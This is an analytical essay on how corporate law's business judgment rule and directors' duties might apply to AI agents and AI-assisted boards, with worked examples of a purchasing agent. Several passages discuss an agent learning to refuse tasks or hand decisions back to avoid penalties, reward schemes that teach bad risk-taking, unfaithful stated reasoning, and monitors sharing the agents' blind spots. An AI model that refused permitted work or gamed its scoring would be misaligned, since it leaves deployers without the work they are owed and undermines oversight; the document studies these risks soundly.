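Someone reviewing an AI agent's decisions can do so without knowing the results, which a court almost never can. A lawsuit usually begins with a loss, so the judge learns of it from the complaint. The manufacturer can ask an auditor to grade the agent's purchases in the week the agent makes them, before anyone knows how the copper price will move. If the audit happens later, the manufacturer can remove subsequent events from the file. The sample has to include decisions that turned out well, because an auditor who receives only failures will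 soon realize that they all failed. A firm that uses another AI as the reviewer would have to test whether knowing the result biases that AI too.

Courts defer to directors partly because they can't trust themselves to assess a decision fairly when they know its result. If blind review works, this argument for deference is weaker for AI. An auditor who doesn't know the result can assess an agent's choice more strictly, including whether it was sensible on the evidence available, without the same risk of unfairness.

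### Why people may be harder on machines

People seem to rely on results even more when a machine makes the decision. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues ran more than 80 randomized experiments comparing how people react to the actions of humans and machines. They concluded that people judge humans largely by intentions and machines largely by outcomes.

In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) analysed the answers of 625 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a character called Alice, followed by nine short stories about her. Some read that Alice was human. Others read one of four descriptions of a machine, which gave it more or less agency (the ability to plan and act) and more or less experience (the ability to feel). In one story, Alice digs through a grave with an excavator without noticing.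 In another, she tries to evacuate a whole town before a tsunami and fails, although she could have saved half of it for certain. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted equations that predict the wrongness rating, W, from perceived harm, H, and perceived intention, I, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
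- Machine with low agency: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I
- Machine with high agency: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

For a terrible accident that nobody intended (H = 1 and I = 0), the equations give a wrongness of 0.365 for the human, 0.578 for the low-agency machine, and 0.413 for the high-agency machine, which is close to the human figure. Describing the machine as able to feel made no reliable difference.

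These are ratings of moral wrongness by people reading very short stories, so they are only indirect evidence of how an auditor would grade a purchase. The basic equation also fits judgments of humans much better than judgments of machines. Still, the pattern suggests that reviewers may not treat an AI's honest mistakes the way courts treat a board's, and may by default treat a well-prepared decision that failed as a malfunction.

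Zhang and colleagues point out that a marketing team could steer people's judgment of a machine by changing how it describes the machine. A developer facing complaints about an accident, for example, might find it useful to describe its product as something that deliberates and plans. A reviewer should therefore decide what standard to apply before reading anyone's description of the system.

### Who pays when a risk fails

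Suppose a board has to choose between two projects. One earns $1 million for certain. The other is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $4 million, so its expected value is $3 million. Shareholders who spread their money over many companies want the risky project. If a hundred companies each took such a project, and the results were independent, together they could expect to earn $300 million, compared with $100 million from a hundred safe projects. The chance that they would earn less than $100 million in total is about 1 in 570.

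Now suppose that a director receives a fixed fee and has to repay the company's losses herself. The safe project costs her nothing. The risky one gives her an even chance of owing $4 million and no share of the gain, so she chooses the safe one and the shareholders give up $2 million in expected value. If she also received a fraction s of any profit, the risky project would be worth 5s − 2 million dollars to her and the safe one s million. She would need more than half of the profits to prefer the risky project, even if risk itself didn't bother her.

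A passage reproduced by Lambert (2011), in *In Defense of Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, makes the same argument in general terms. Companies are useful largely because they let diversified investors accept more risk, and personal liability would push the people in charge to take less. Schwarcz (2024), in *Corporate Governance and Risk-taking*, argues that even sensible decisions can be expected to fail sometimes. If managers take a risk that the statistics reasonably justified, nobody should presume them to be at fault when the unlikely failure happens.

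Rachlinski's history of trust law shows what can happen without this protection. Trustees invest money on behalf of others, as directors do. In the eighteenth century, English courts made trustees make up any loss on investments outside an approved list, which at first contained only government bonds. Trustees mostly kept to safe investments with low returns.

Directors in Delaware are in a very different position. In *Gagliardi v. Trifoods* (1996), the ousted founder of a food company alleged that the board had ruined the company within 18 months through a grandiose plan for growth. He said the board had, among other things, built a factory it didn't need and overpaid for the licence to a product called Steak-umms. The Court of Chancery dismissed his claim about these decisions without a trial, holding that they fell within ordinary business judgment even if they were "unwise, foolish, or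 even stupid in the circumstances".

### A model of the best standard

Engert and Goldlücke built a formal model to find out when this leniency serves shareholders. The shareholders in the model are indifferent to risk, but the manager they hire dislikes it. She can make an effort to learn q, the probability that a risky project will succeed, or she can remain uninformed. Then she chooses between the risky project and a safe one. The risky project is worth taking if q is greater than

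(safe result − bad result) / (good result − bad result).

For the two projects above, this is (1 + 4) / (10 + 4), or about 36%.

If the risky project fails, the shareholders can sue. The court can tell whether the manager informed herself, but it gets only a noisy estimate of q. If the estimate is below the court's standard, she is liable and loses everything she owns. Choosing the safe project never makes her liable, because courts can rarely work out what an untried project would have earned.

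The best rule depends on how the shareholders pay her. If she earns a fixed salary, even a slight chance of liability makes her choose the safe project, however good the risky one is, so she has no reason to find out q. If her pay rises in proportion to profits, the best rule holds her liable for failing to inform herself but never for her choice. Her dislike of risk already makes her too cautious under this kind of pay, and liability for the choice would make her even more cautious.

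Stock options and bonuses can reward a large gain without punishing a large loss. A manager with such a contract may take too many risks, and liability for bad choices can restrain her. But liability helps only if the court's estimate of q is precise enough. If the estimate is too noisy, the court punishes managers who made good choices along with those who made bad ones, and shareholders have to pay all managers more for bearing that risk. In the model, if hindsight bias makes the court systematically underestimate q after a failure, the court should lower its standard by the same amount.

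This result resembles Delaware's rule, but it applies only to managers with no personal stake in any of the projects. Engert and Goldlücke note that a private benefit from the risky project would fundamentally change the analysis, and they leave the duty of loyalty to future work.

The model also assumes that a liable manager pays in full. Spamann, of Harvard Law School, drops this assumption. If courts could adjust the penalty to how certain they are, even a noisy estimate would be worth using, and the main reason to ignore it would be the cost of litigation. He treats leaving directors alone as a trade-off, since lawsuits are expensive and add little when directors' shares already give them fairly good incentives. Spamann's version is more useful for AI because reviewing a logged decision can cost far less than a lawsuit, and a reviewer can respond to a doubtful decision with a penalty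 much milder than ruin, such as lowering the agent's spending limit.

### Whether an AI would become too cautious

An AI agent has no salary or savings, so it can't be afraid of losing them. It could still learn a director's caution in training if the developer scores decisions in a way that resembles liability. Suppose the developer gives a model 1 point for any profit and takes away 1 point for any loss. The safe project then scores 1 every time, and the risky project scores 0 on average. Training that favours high scores will push the model towards the safe project, even though its average profit is a third of the risky project's. If the score is instead the profit in millions of dollars, the safe project scores 1 and the risky project averages 3, so training will push the model towards the risky project.

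A developer can also make the opposite mistake. A model that earns a point for any profit over $5 million, with no penalty for a loss, will score higher on average by taking the risky project, even when the project has only a 10% chance of success. At those odds the company would lose $2.6 million on average. Stock options can encourage managers to take bad risks in the same way. With either mistake, the model's attitude to risk comes from how profits and losses are scored, though how strongly a real system would respond is an empirical question.

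Penalties for bad results may also lead an agent to do less. If nobody scores the profit it missed, the agent can avoid penalties by refusing tasks or handing every decision back to a person, just as a director can by choosing the safe project. A developer can correct this more easily than a court can, because the developer can simulate the option the agent rejected. Engert and Goldlücke consider a similar case, in which the court can see what the untaken project would have earned. They find that the manager should still never be liable for choosing the safe project after informing herself, but that the court can now penalize her for staying uninformed, whichever project she chooses. Under some conditions, shareholders can then pay her a flat wage and still get the decisions they want.

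If a developer scores only how well an agent informed itself, the agent's choices don't affect its scores, and training can't teach it to choose well. Another of their results seems to support scoring this way, because it finds that the best rule imposes no liability for the choice when becoming informed takes the manager little effort, and an agent can often look things up easily. But that result assumes that an informed manager who gains nothing personally from either option will choose the one that is better for shareholders. A director already has that judgment when she joins the board, while an AI model in training may not have it yet.

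A better approach is to score the choice by its expected value when it was made. In the example, the risky project would earn 3 points whether it went on to make $10 million or lose $4 million. The agent would still learn which risks to take, but luck would not affect its score. This is possible only if the developer knows the probabilities, as it does in a simulation it has built. In real markets, the developer would have to estimate them and would face the same problem as the court, which has only a noisy estimate of q.

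Liability can make the deployer cautious too. If a bank charges a flat fee for its bill-paying agent and has to cover every loss, it is in the position of the director with a fixed fee. It will probably set low payment limits and require the customer's approval for anything unusual, even when customers would prefer an agent that did more. The manufacturer that uses its own copper agent keeps the gains as well as the losses, so it has no such reason to hold the agent back. A large deployer can also spread losses over many transactions, which a director can't do with her savings. The argument from excessive caution is therefore weaker for deployers than for directors, and it depends on the contract. (It also concerns only losses within the business, and harm to outsiders raises different issues.)

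### What the reviewer knows about the business

"The judges are not business experts," the Supreme Court of Michigan said in 1919. In Engert and Goldlücke's model, this lack of expertise is part of the noise in the court's estimate. They accept that specialized courts might judge well enough to hold managers liable for the substance of their decisions, and they think the question is ultimately empirical.

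A judge may not understand the industry, and she may not know everything that the directors knew. It is hard for a court to find out what directors knew, as the disagreement over Trans Union's board showed. An auditor can find out far more about the information in front of an AI agent, because the deployer can keep a copy of every price, document and message that the agent retrieved before it signed the copper contract. The record will still be incomplete, since a model also draws on what it absorbed in training, and no log lists that.

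The gap in expertise between reviewer and decision-maker varies more with AI agents than with company directors. The manufacturer's purchasing manager may have bought copper for twenty years, which would make her better placed to assess the agent than most judges are to assess a merger. In other fields the agent may know more than anyone available to review it, so a reviewer who disagrees with it may be the one who is wrong. She can still check whether it used the right figures and considered the obvious alternatives, and if it has made enough decisions, she can also look at how they turned out.

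### One failure and two hundred decisions

Results can still be evidence of how well a decision was made. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that bad outcomes can indicate bad decision-making and proposes a framework for deciding how much weight courts should give them. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that writers on hindsight bias have not properly separated it from the rational use of results. Baron and Hershey agree that results can be informative when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or when she sees a series of similar decisions. They compare the series to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck, where each card gives a little information about the proportion of red ones.

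The number of decisions a reviewer sees makes a large difference. Suppose careful agents succeed in 80% of their decisions and careless ones in 60%, and the reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular agent is careless. Then she sees it fail once. Careless agents fail twice as often as careful ones (40% versus 20%), so the failure doubles the odds that this agent is careless, from 1:9 to 2:9. The probability rises from 10% to about 18%, which means the agent is still much more likely to be careful.

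Ten decisions don't settle the matter either. If the agent fails in four of them, the rate expected of a careless agent, the probability that it is careless is still only 24%. After 200 decisions, however, a careful agent will have about 160 successes and a careless one about 120, and chance will usually move either total by only six or seven. If the reviewer sets the cutoff at 141 successes, she will misclassify an agent of either kind about one time in a thousand.

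Even over many years, a board makes few big decisions, such as selling the company, and they differ from one another. A court that judged directors by results would therefore mostly be rewarding and punishing luck. An AI purchasing agent, however, may place 200 similar orders in a month. Its success rate is good evidence of the quality of its decisions, and a manufacturer that ignored that rate because of the business judgment rule would lose some of the best information it has. It may therefore be partly reasonable to give results more weight when judging machines than when judging people, at least for machines that repeat similar tasks.

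The success rate is evidence about the agent in general, but the agent may be more or less careful than usual with any one purchase. To know whether it handled the copper contract properly, the manufacturer still has to look at that decision.

Running the agent repeatedly on the same facts can show whether its decision was typical. If it signs the year-long contract in 97 of 100 runs, the manufacturer can expect it to do the same in similar circumstances. If it signs in only three, the original decision was a fluke, and the problem is instead that the agent occasionally commits the firm to something it would normally reject. The reviewer can then change one fact at a time. If the agent buys the same amount of copper when the warehouse is already full, it probably didn't take inventory into account.

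However, re-running the decision a hundred times does not produce a hundred independent results, because the copper price fell by a third only once and every run that signed the contract would have lost money in the same way. To learn whether signing was a good bet, the manufacturer would have to simulate many possible prices, using only what was known on the day of the decision. The average result across those simulations measures the quality of the decision at the time, which is what process-based review is meant to assess.

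### Where a long record misleads

The calculation for 200 decisions assumes that each result is independent of the others, but an agent's results often aren't. If it based all 200 orders on the same mistaken forecast, they will tend to fail together. To find the equivalent number of independent decisions, divide the total, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between any two results. With a correlation of 0.1, 200 decisions are equivalent to a little under ten independent ones, so the reviewer can learn very little from them, much as in the earlier case of four failures out of ten.

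Adding more copies of the agent may not help. If 200 manufacturers use the same model and it misreads a certain kind of contract clause, they may all make the same mistake in the same week. Two hundred boards would also share some mistakes, since directors read the same newspapers and hire the same consultants, but they don't share a single set of learned habits.

Conditions also change. A good record from a year of steady prices doesn't show whether an agent knows what to do in a shortage. The developer may replace the underlying model, in which case part of the record belongs to a different system. As a firm comes to trust its agent, it will probably assign harder decisions, and the agent's success rate may drop even though it is as careful as before.

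Decisions that rarely end in disaster are the hardest to judge by their results. An agent that makes one ruinous decision in a thousand, on average, has an 82% chance of getting through 200 decisions without one, so a clean record does little to distinguish it from an agent that would never make such a mistake. Even if the 200 decisions were independent, a clean record would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The manufacturer can't wait for several disasters to get a better estimate. A single disaster would also be weak evidence against the agent, because a careful agent may have taken a small, justified risk. For decisions of this kind, the manufacturer, much like a court reviewing the sale of a company, has to examine how the agent decided.

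## Directors who decide with AI, and AI in a director's place

Boards already use AI to prepare their decisions. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group announced that it had introduced a specialist AI system into its boardroom, where it reportedly serves mainly to help executives prepare for meetings (Bell, 2026, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*). If a decision prepared this way goes wrong and shareholders sue, the AI's analysis may be more thorough than the directors' own. Whether that helps the directors depends on whose deliberation the business judgment rule protects.

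### Relying on other people's work

No director can check everything personally, so section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on what others tell them. Trans Union's directors invoked this provision without success. For reports from the company's own officers, employees and board committees, good faith is the main condition. For information from an outsider, such as an investment bank, the directors must also reasonably believe that the subject is within the outsider's expertise, and the outsider must have been chosen with reasonable care. Langenbucher (2025) notes in *Ownership and Trust* that courts examine those two conditions strictly and do not apply the business judgment rule to them.

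German courts require more of directors. In the *Ision* case of 2011, a company's executive board had raised capital by a method that the courts later declared illegal. The method came from a member of the supervisory board (the separate body that oversees a German company's executives), who was also a partner in the law firm working on the transaction. The executives said they had relied on him and his firm in good faith, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected this defence. It held that directors bear the risk of misunderstanding the law even if they are not lawyers, and that each director must check the plausibility of an expert's advice against their own knowledge and experience.

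### Neither a tool nor an expert

Langenbucher illustrates the difficulty with a company considering selling its shares to the public for the first time. The board wants to predict what investors will pay. Traditionally, an analyst would fit a line across comparable listed companies, relating their return on equity to their price-to-book ratio, which compares a company's market value with its value in the accounts. The directors can see what drives this forecast and debate whether it is the right thing to rely on.

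A machine-learning system can search far more data and find its own variables. Some, such as the company's credit rating, will make sense to an analyst. Others might not, such as the chief executive's attractiveness, recent sunshine, or the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange. If the system is a black box, nobody can see which variables mattered, so the directors can't tell whether its forecast depends on the credit rating or the number of coffee shops.

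If courts treated such a system as a tool, like a calculator or a spreadsheet, the directors would only need to make sure that it met the market standard and that their staff used it properly. But a system can meet that standard and still be wrong about their company, because its training data were biased or conditions have changed. If courts treated it as an expert, they would look for the safeguards that work with people. Section 141(e) refers to persons, and the German plausibility check assumes that directors can discuss the advice with whoever gave it. Langenbucher argues that no such conversation takes place with an AI, even if a language model makes it seem so.

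Her argument is stronger for the prediction systems she mainly has in mind than for current language models. A director can ask a language model why its estimate is so low, point out a competitor it left out, and get a revised estimate. The director may learn something useful this way, as Trans Union's board would have if it had questioned Romans, but can't assume that the model's explanation accurately describes how it arrived at the original figure.

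A board may also be able to get around the statute's wording by having the chief financial officer run the system and put its forecast in his own report, so that the board is relying on an officer. Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, discusses a similar problem in Australian law. Directors there can avoid responsibility for what a delegate does if they had reasonable grounds to think the delegate was reliable and competent. Bell asks whether a delegate who uses AI has to be competent at the task, at using AI, or at both. He suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they used AI to prepare a report, how they used it, and how they verified the results. With that disclosure, directors would at least know what to ask about.

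### Owning the decision

Langenbucher starts from the principle that directors must own their decisions, and she doesn't try to fit AI into either category. Directors can get help, but they must make the final judgment themselves. A board that commits itself in advance to following an AI's recommendation has given up its authority, as it would if it made the same promise to a human adviser. This is true whether or not anyone can explain how the AI works.

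Some scholars think that relying on a black box is a way of giving up authority. Langenbucher disagrees, because the output is usually only one element of a decision. Her example is a pharmaceutical company deciding whether to invest in further research after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has suggested some promising structures. The directors need to know how reliable the results are, whether anyone can test them and what the tests would cost, but not how AlphaFold produced them. They can then weigh the possible profit against the possible loss, as boards routinely do without AI.

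A bank's board can't reason the same way about a black box that decides who gets a loan. The law forbids banks to refuse credit because of protected characteristics such as sex. The bank can remove these characteristics from the data, but the system may find substitutes for them, such as a first name, which can indicate sex or ethnicity, or what someone does on Saturdays, which can indicate religion. The board may not weigh the system's profits against the risk that it discriminates illegally, because obeying the law is not a business judgment. How much the board has to find out depends on how courts interpret the discrimination rules. If a bank can comply just by excluding the protected characteristics from the inputs, it may be able to use a black box, but a stricter interpretation might prohibit this.

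Langenbucher combines these ideas in a matrix. One dimension is trust, or how much discretion directors have over the subject. The other is ownership, or how little they relied on others to reach the decision. The table applies the matrix to AI, using her examples except for the market forecast.

| Subject of the decision | High ownership | Low ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment (high trust) | Low scrutiny: investing in research prompted by AlphaFold | Medium scrutiny: a strategy based mainly on an AI's market forecast |
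| Compliance with the law (low trust) | Medium scrutiny: lending with an explainable model and a limited list of data | Enhanced scrutiny: automated lending with a black box |

A decision can belong in several cells. In the lending example, the bank's choice to cut costs is a business judgment, while its choice of a system that might discriminate is partly a compliance matter.

The trust dimension is more convincing. It explains why opacity may be acceptable in research but not in lending. The ownership dimension fits Delaware law less well, because a board there usually strengthens its defence by relying on a carefully chosen expert. Disney's directors, for example, benefited from having a pay consultant. Langenbucher leaves the detailed duties to later work, so the matrix doesn't specify what a judge applying medium scrutiny would do.

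### Whether a board must use AI

Avoiding AI may also become risky for directors. Helleringer and Möslein argue that a board may eventually count as uninformed if it makes a major decision without AI. They call this the AI judgment rule. If AI can analyse relevant data faster and more thoroughly than people can, a board that ignores AI will find it harder to claim that it was informed. They make the same argument about Germany's statute, which requires "appropriate information". Courts might even expect directors to use AI to correct their known biases.

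They present this as a foreseeable development, and their evidence that AI improves decisions is fairly thin. They cite Coca-Cola's report that data-driven marketing increased sales by 189%, but that figure can hardly describe the company's total sales. They also recognize that directors may weigh the cost of more information against its benefits, although courts can review how directors do this.

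Their argument works best where relevant data are plentiful and the future is likely to resemble the past. In an unprecedented geopolitical crisis, there may be no useful data. They report that when a company hires an executive, 70% of the variation in later performance remains unexplained. In such cases the directors still have to use their experience and intuition.

Patrick O'Malley, whom Bell quotes, goes further and suggests that courts will increasingly ask whether a board used every AI tool that could have added value. Bell thinks requiring boards to consult the whole "universe" of digital information may be too prescriptive. In his view, the main question for a board is whether it has enough reliable information to decide.

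Bell's version is closer to *Van Gorkom*, where the directors lost because they failed to ask an easy and obvious question. As AI gets cheaper, there will be more questions of that kind. If a system could find an unusual termination clause in a merger agreement in two minutes, and nobody else had time to read the agreement, a board that didn't use the system might have trouble explaining why. But a board that had a lawyer read the agreement would still be informed, because its duty is to obtain the important information, whether through AI or by other means.

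### When a director simply agrees with the AI

Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could rely on the business judgment rule. He said this in a public lecture, not a court ruling, but he based his view on Australian cases about what counts as a business judgment. In *ASIC v Rich* (2009), Justice Austin held that the statutory defence requires a conscious decision to act or not to act, so a director who never considered the question has not made a business judgment. In *United Petroleum v Herbert Smith Freehills* (2018), Justice Elliott held that a director's belief in a decision is rational if it rests on an arguable reasoning process, even an unconvincing one, but not otherwise. Bell also notes that, on the current authorities, the director bears the burden of proving that she meets the rule's conditions.

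Suppose the manufacturer's board has to approve the copper contract itself, and an AI system recommends signing. One director reads the recommendation and votes yes. Her colleague asks how accurate the system's forecasts have been, what would happen to the firm if the price fell by a third, and whether a six-month contract would be enough. He then votes yes without understanding how the system works. On Bell's view, she probably has no protection, however good the AI's analysis was, because none of the reasoning was hers. Her colleague did reason about how far to rely on the system, and the cases don't require his reasoning to be convincing.

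Cowger (2023), in *Corporate Fiduciary Duty in the Age of Algorithms*, also argues that the business judgment rule should not apply when a fiduciary defers to AI. He thinks statutes granting directors immunity do not apply to their use of AI either. He is concerned partly about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when one suspects it is wrong, and reports that experts, too, tend to dismiss their own doubts. This is a reason to doubt a director who says she considered the recommendation and happened to agree with it. Cowger's objection is to deference rather than to AI as such, since he expects AI to make fiduciary duties easier to fulfil in some respects.

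One objection to requiring directors to think for themselves is that an AI may make better decisions, so the rule could cost shareholders money. Langenbucher cites studies suggesting that people working with an AI sometimes make worse decisions than the AI alone. She responds that it doesn't matter whether another decision-maker would be more capable, because the shareholders didn't vote for it. This explains who has authority, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is good for shareholders. A more practical answer is that directors rarely have enough evidence to know that an AI is better at decisions like selling the company. They may have enough for routine purchases, but a board doesn't normally decide those itself.

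### What opacity does to the case for deference

In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) question whether courts should still defer to boards that depend on systems their directors don't understand. They argue that courts have deferred because directors made their own decisions and knew more about the business than judges did. Both assumptions weaken when an opaque system does much of the reasoning. They would keep the business judgment rule for boards that use AI to support their judgment, but not for boards that let AI replace it, because the rule would then protect abdication rather than discretion.

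An AI system's opacity mainly weakens one of the reasons for deference that Engert and Goldlücke list, directors' greater expertise. Opacity doesn't make judges less prone to hindsight bias, or directors less afraid of paying for failed risks. The argument from expertise also keeps some force, since a judge probably understands the system no better than the directors do and still knows less about the company. Opacity is therefore a better reason to examine how the directors used the system than to start reviewing the merits of their decision.

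Montagnani and Passador mostly recommend that kind of examination. A board could keep records of its deliberation, set up a procedure for handling strange outputs, and document when and why it disagreed with the AI. They find a model in the EU's AI Act, which sets rules on human oversight, documentation and risk management for AI systems, though it does not regulate boards. They also warn that such records can become a ritual that replaces judgment. A minute stating that "the board considered the AI's recommendation" would be true of both directors in the copper example, so the record would need to list the questions they asked to distinguish them.

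An AI system can also serve someone else's interests. Montagnani and Passador compare this with the 2011 *Del Monte* litigation, in which a Delaware court faulted directors for failing to question financial advisers who had a conflict of interest. They expect courts to require similar care with AI that outside firms supply. If a supplier earns a fee whenever a company makes an acquisition that the supplier's software recommends, the directors should find that out before relying on the recommendation. They can do so by reading the supplier's contract, even if they never understand the model.

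### When agents run the company's operations

A company's directors never hear about most of what it does. The manufacturer's directors may not have known about the copper contract until the price had fallen, and the business judgment rule doesn't protect a decision they never made. Shareholders who wanted to hold them responsible would have to argue that they had failed to oversee the company.

In Delaware, this duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). The state's Supreme Court applied it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the company's board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety, and the court allowed their claim to proceed. Helleringer and Möslein summarize the two cases as requiring a board to make a good-faith attempt to set up a system that gives it the information it needs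 to respond to risks. *Marchand* concerns a company's "central compliance risks" in particular.

Directors aren't liable for the failure of a monitoring system if they made a real effort to create and use it. But a board that makes no such effort acts in bad faith, so a charter clause that removes damages for carelessness won't protect it.

Discrimination is clearly a central compliance risk for a bank whose agents approve loans. The copper contract is different, because losing money when a price falls is an ordinary business risk, and the Citigroup directors defeated a claim about far larger business losses. The manufacturer's board would be in more danger if its agents were buying from suppliers the company is legally barred from using, and nobody had arranged for the board to hear about it.

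To explain how much directors can leave to managers, Bell draws on *ASIC v Bekier*, which he describes as the first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI. Justice Lee held that directors may generally rely on what managers tell them without verifying it, but must inquire if they know, or should know, facts that would make a careful director suspicious. For example, if a quarterly report shows that purchasing agents exceeded their spending limits three times, the directors can't simply accept a manager's assurance that the agents work well. Lee also advised boards to adopt formal policies on AI so that they don't ignore its unofficial use.

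AI agents are harder to oversee than employees because they act faster. An agent that places 200 orders a month will place 600 between quarterly board meetings, so someone below the board needs the power to stop it. Helleringer and Möslein suggest that AI could help with monitoring, for instance by predicting where violations are likely. This would be useful, but a monitor built on the same model as the agents might miss the same problems. The board should probably ask whether anyone has tested the monitor with planted violations.

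### An AI on the board

Bell describes several organizations that have announced that an AI has joined their board or management. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board. In 2022 the games company NetDragon named a virtual robot, Tang Yu, as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. In 2024 the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales announced an AI board adviser called Alice Ing, which it said had an IQ of 155.

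These titles don't give an AI a director's legal status. Australia's Corporations Act requires a director to be an individual aged at least 18, and Delaware's statute requires a natural person. Vital was an observer and could not vote, but the firm's managing director said the board had agreed to make no positive investment decision without Vital's corroboration. Such an agreement can give an algorithm without a vote more power than any single director. Bell finds it close to a veto and hard to reconcile with a board that decides collectively.

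Under Australian law, an outsider whose instructions or wishes the board customarily follows is a shadow director, who owes a director's duties despite never being appointed. A company can be a shadow director because it is a legal person, but an AI system can't. Bell asks why an AI system with enough influence should not have to meet the same standards, and whether the firm that supplied it, the firm that used it, or both would be responsible for it.

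Martin Petrin, whom Bell also quotes, predicts that AI will gradually replace human directors until a single system both governs and manages the company. To allow even one AI director, a legislature would have to decide whether an AI can owe legal duties and who would be accountable if it breached them.

Legal personality may be the easier problem. Companies are legal persons without being human, and some academics have argued for giving AI systems some form of personhood. Accountability is harder because an AI system, unlike a company, has no assets. This might matter less than it seems for carelessness, since most Delaware directors don't pay damages for it either, and a court could still block a deal that an AI director had voted for. For disloyalty, where human directors do pay, the legislature would need to require insurance or make the supplier liable. In either case, people would be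 paying for the AI's breach, and the threat of damages would influence them more than it influenced the AI.

If these problems were solved, a court could apply parts of the business judgment rule to an AI director quite easily. It could check what information the system had and whether its vote had a rational business purpose. Independence would be more difficult. An AI has no shares to sell or job to lose, but someone chose it, configured it and can replace it. If that person is the chief executive, a court would have good reason not to count the AI as independent when the board votes on his pay. (Whether an AI can act in good faith is a further problem.)

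### Whose act it is when an agent acts

A recent American decision suggests how courts may treat AI agents in the meantime. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can use websites for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025 to keep the assistant off its site, relying partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the order on 4 August. The opinion's central point, quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), is that when a customer gives the assistant a task on Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity.

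The court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. According to a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The court concluded that the assistant can't operate wholly independently, because it needs direction from the user and instructions from the servers. Although the navigation instructions came from Perplexity, the court attributed the access to the person who had requested it.

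Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes this as a question of first impression, meaning there was no precedent to follow. The ruling is preliminary. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law and a similar Californian one, and sent the case back to the district court. Retail Insight Network reports that they limited the decision to the facts of the case and set no broader principle about AI agents or liability in other areas of law.

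The decision fits how lawyers treat boards, where a person remains the legal decision-maker even when an AI does much of the work. It is less clear that the same reasoning would cover the copper agent. A Comet user asks for a particular item, while the manufacturer may have told its agent months earlier to keep the factory supplied and never mentioned a year-long contract. A court could still hold the manufacturer to the contract because the manufacturer gave the agent the power to sign. But no person deliberated about that contract, so to find out whether the purchase was carefully considered, the manufacturer will have to examine the agent's deliberation.

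## How to assess the quality of an AI's deliberation

The manufacturer's agent buys parts as well as copper. On 3 March it signs a $2 million contract with a foundry for a year's supply of aluminium pump housings. The foundry becomes insolvent in August, before delivering anything. The manufacturer loses its deposit and pays $300,000 extra to get the housings from another foundry in a hurry. It wants to know whether the agent was careless or unlucky.

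A reviewer first has to establish what the agent could have known on 3 March. The foundry's published accounts showed heavy debts, and three weeks earlier a trade magazine had reported that the foundry's largest customer was moving its orders elsewhere. The foundry was also $180,000 cheaper than the next best offer. The foundry's bank stopped lending to it in July, but nobody could have known that in March, so the reviewer has to ignore it.

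### One contract, two agents

Suppose the agent's records look like one of the two columns below.

| Evidence | Careful agent | Grossly careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 14, several of them about the foundry's finances | 1, for suppliers of aluminium housings |
| Documents opened | The foundry's accounts, the magazine article, four quotations, the draft contract | The foundry's quotation |
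| Other tool calls | Ordered a credit report and calculated the loss if the foundry failed | Filled in the contract form and signed it |
| Alternatives compared | Three other foundries, and splitting the order between two | None |
| Stated uncertainty | An 8% chance that the foundry would fail within the year | "The supplier is reliable" |
| Questions to a human | Asked the purchasing manager whether the saving justified the risk | None |
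| Time and computation | 25 minutes, $6 | 40 seconds, 10 cents |

Both agents chose the same foundry and lost money. The careful agent had talked the foundry down from a $600,000 deposit to $100,000. Compared with the next best offer, its contract would save $180,000 if the foundry survived and cost $400,000 more if it failed. The contract was worth signing if the chance of failure was below about 31%. At an 8% chance of failure, it would save about $134,000 on average.

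The careless agent paid the full deposit, so a failure would cost $900,000. With an 8% chance of failure, the contract was still better than the next best offer by about $94,000 on average. A reviewer who scored only expected value would therefore give the agent a fairly good mark. But the agent didn't know the odds or the other prices, and it would probably have signed with a much weaker foundry just as readily. Technicolor's directors similarly approved a fair price without informing themselves. The manufacturer has to examine how the agent made this decision to predict how it will handle the next contract.

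Some of the evidence in the table is more reliable than the rest. The software that runs the agent can log searches, documents and tool calls automatically, so the agent can't easily misreport them. The stated uncertainty comes from the model's own text, which may not reflect what determined the decision. The reviewer can still check the stated probabilities against outcomes over many contracts. If the agent gives a hundred suppliers an 8% chance of failure, about eight of them should fail.

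A reviewer can use a log to prove that the agent opened a document, but not that the document made any difference, so the reviewer should look for effects in what the agent did next. For example, the careful agent ordered a credit report just after it opened the magazine article, and then negotiated a smaller deposit. The reviewer could also re-run the agent without the article and see whether it negotiates the deposit down as often.

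The time and computation an agent uses are the weakest evidence of careful deliberation, since it can spend 25 minutes repeating the same search. They are even weaker evidence if the developer rewards them in training, because the agent will learn to search more whether or not it needs to.

### How much searching is enough

Few reviewers would have trouble judging the two agents in the table. It is harder to judge an agent that read the accounts and compared four quotations but missed the magazine article, because whether it was careless depends on the standard applied.

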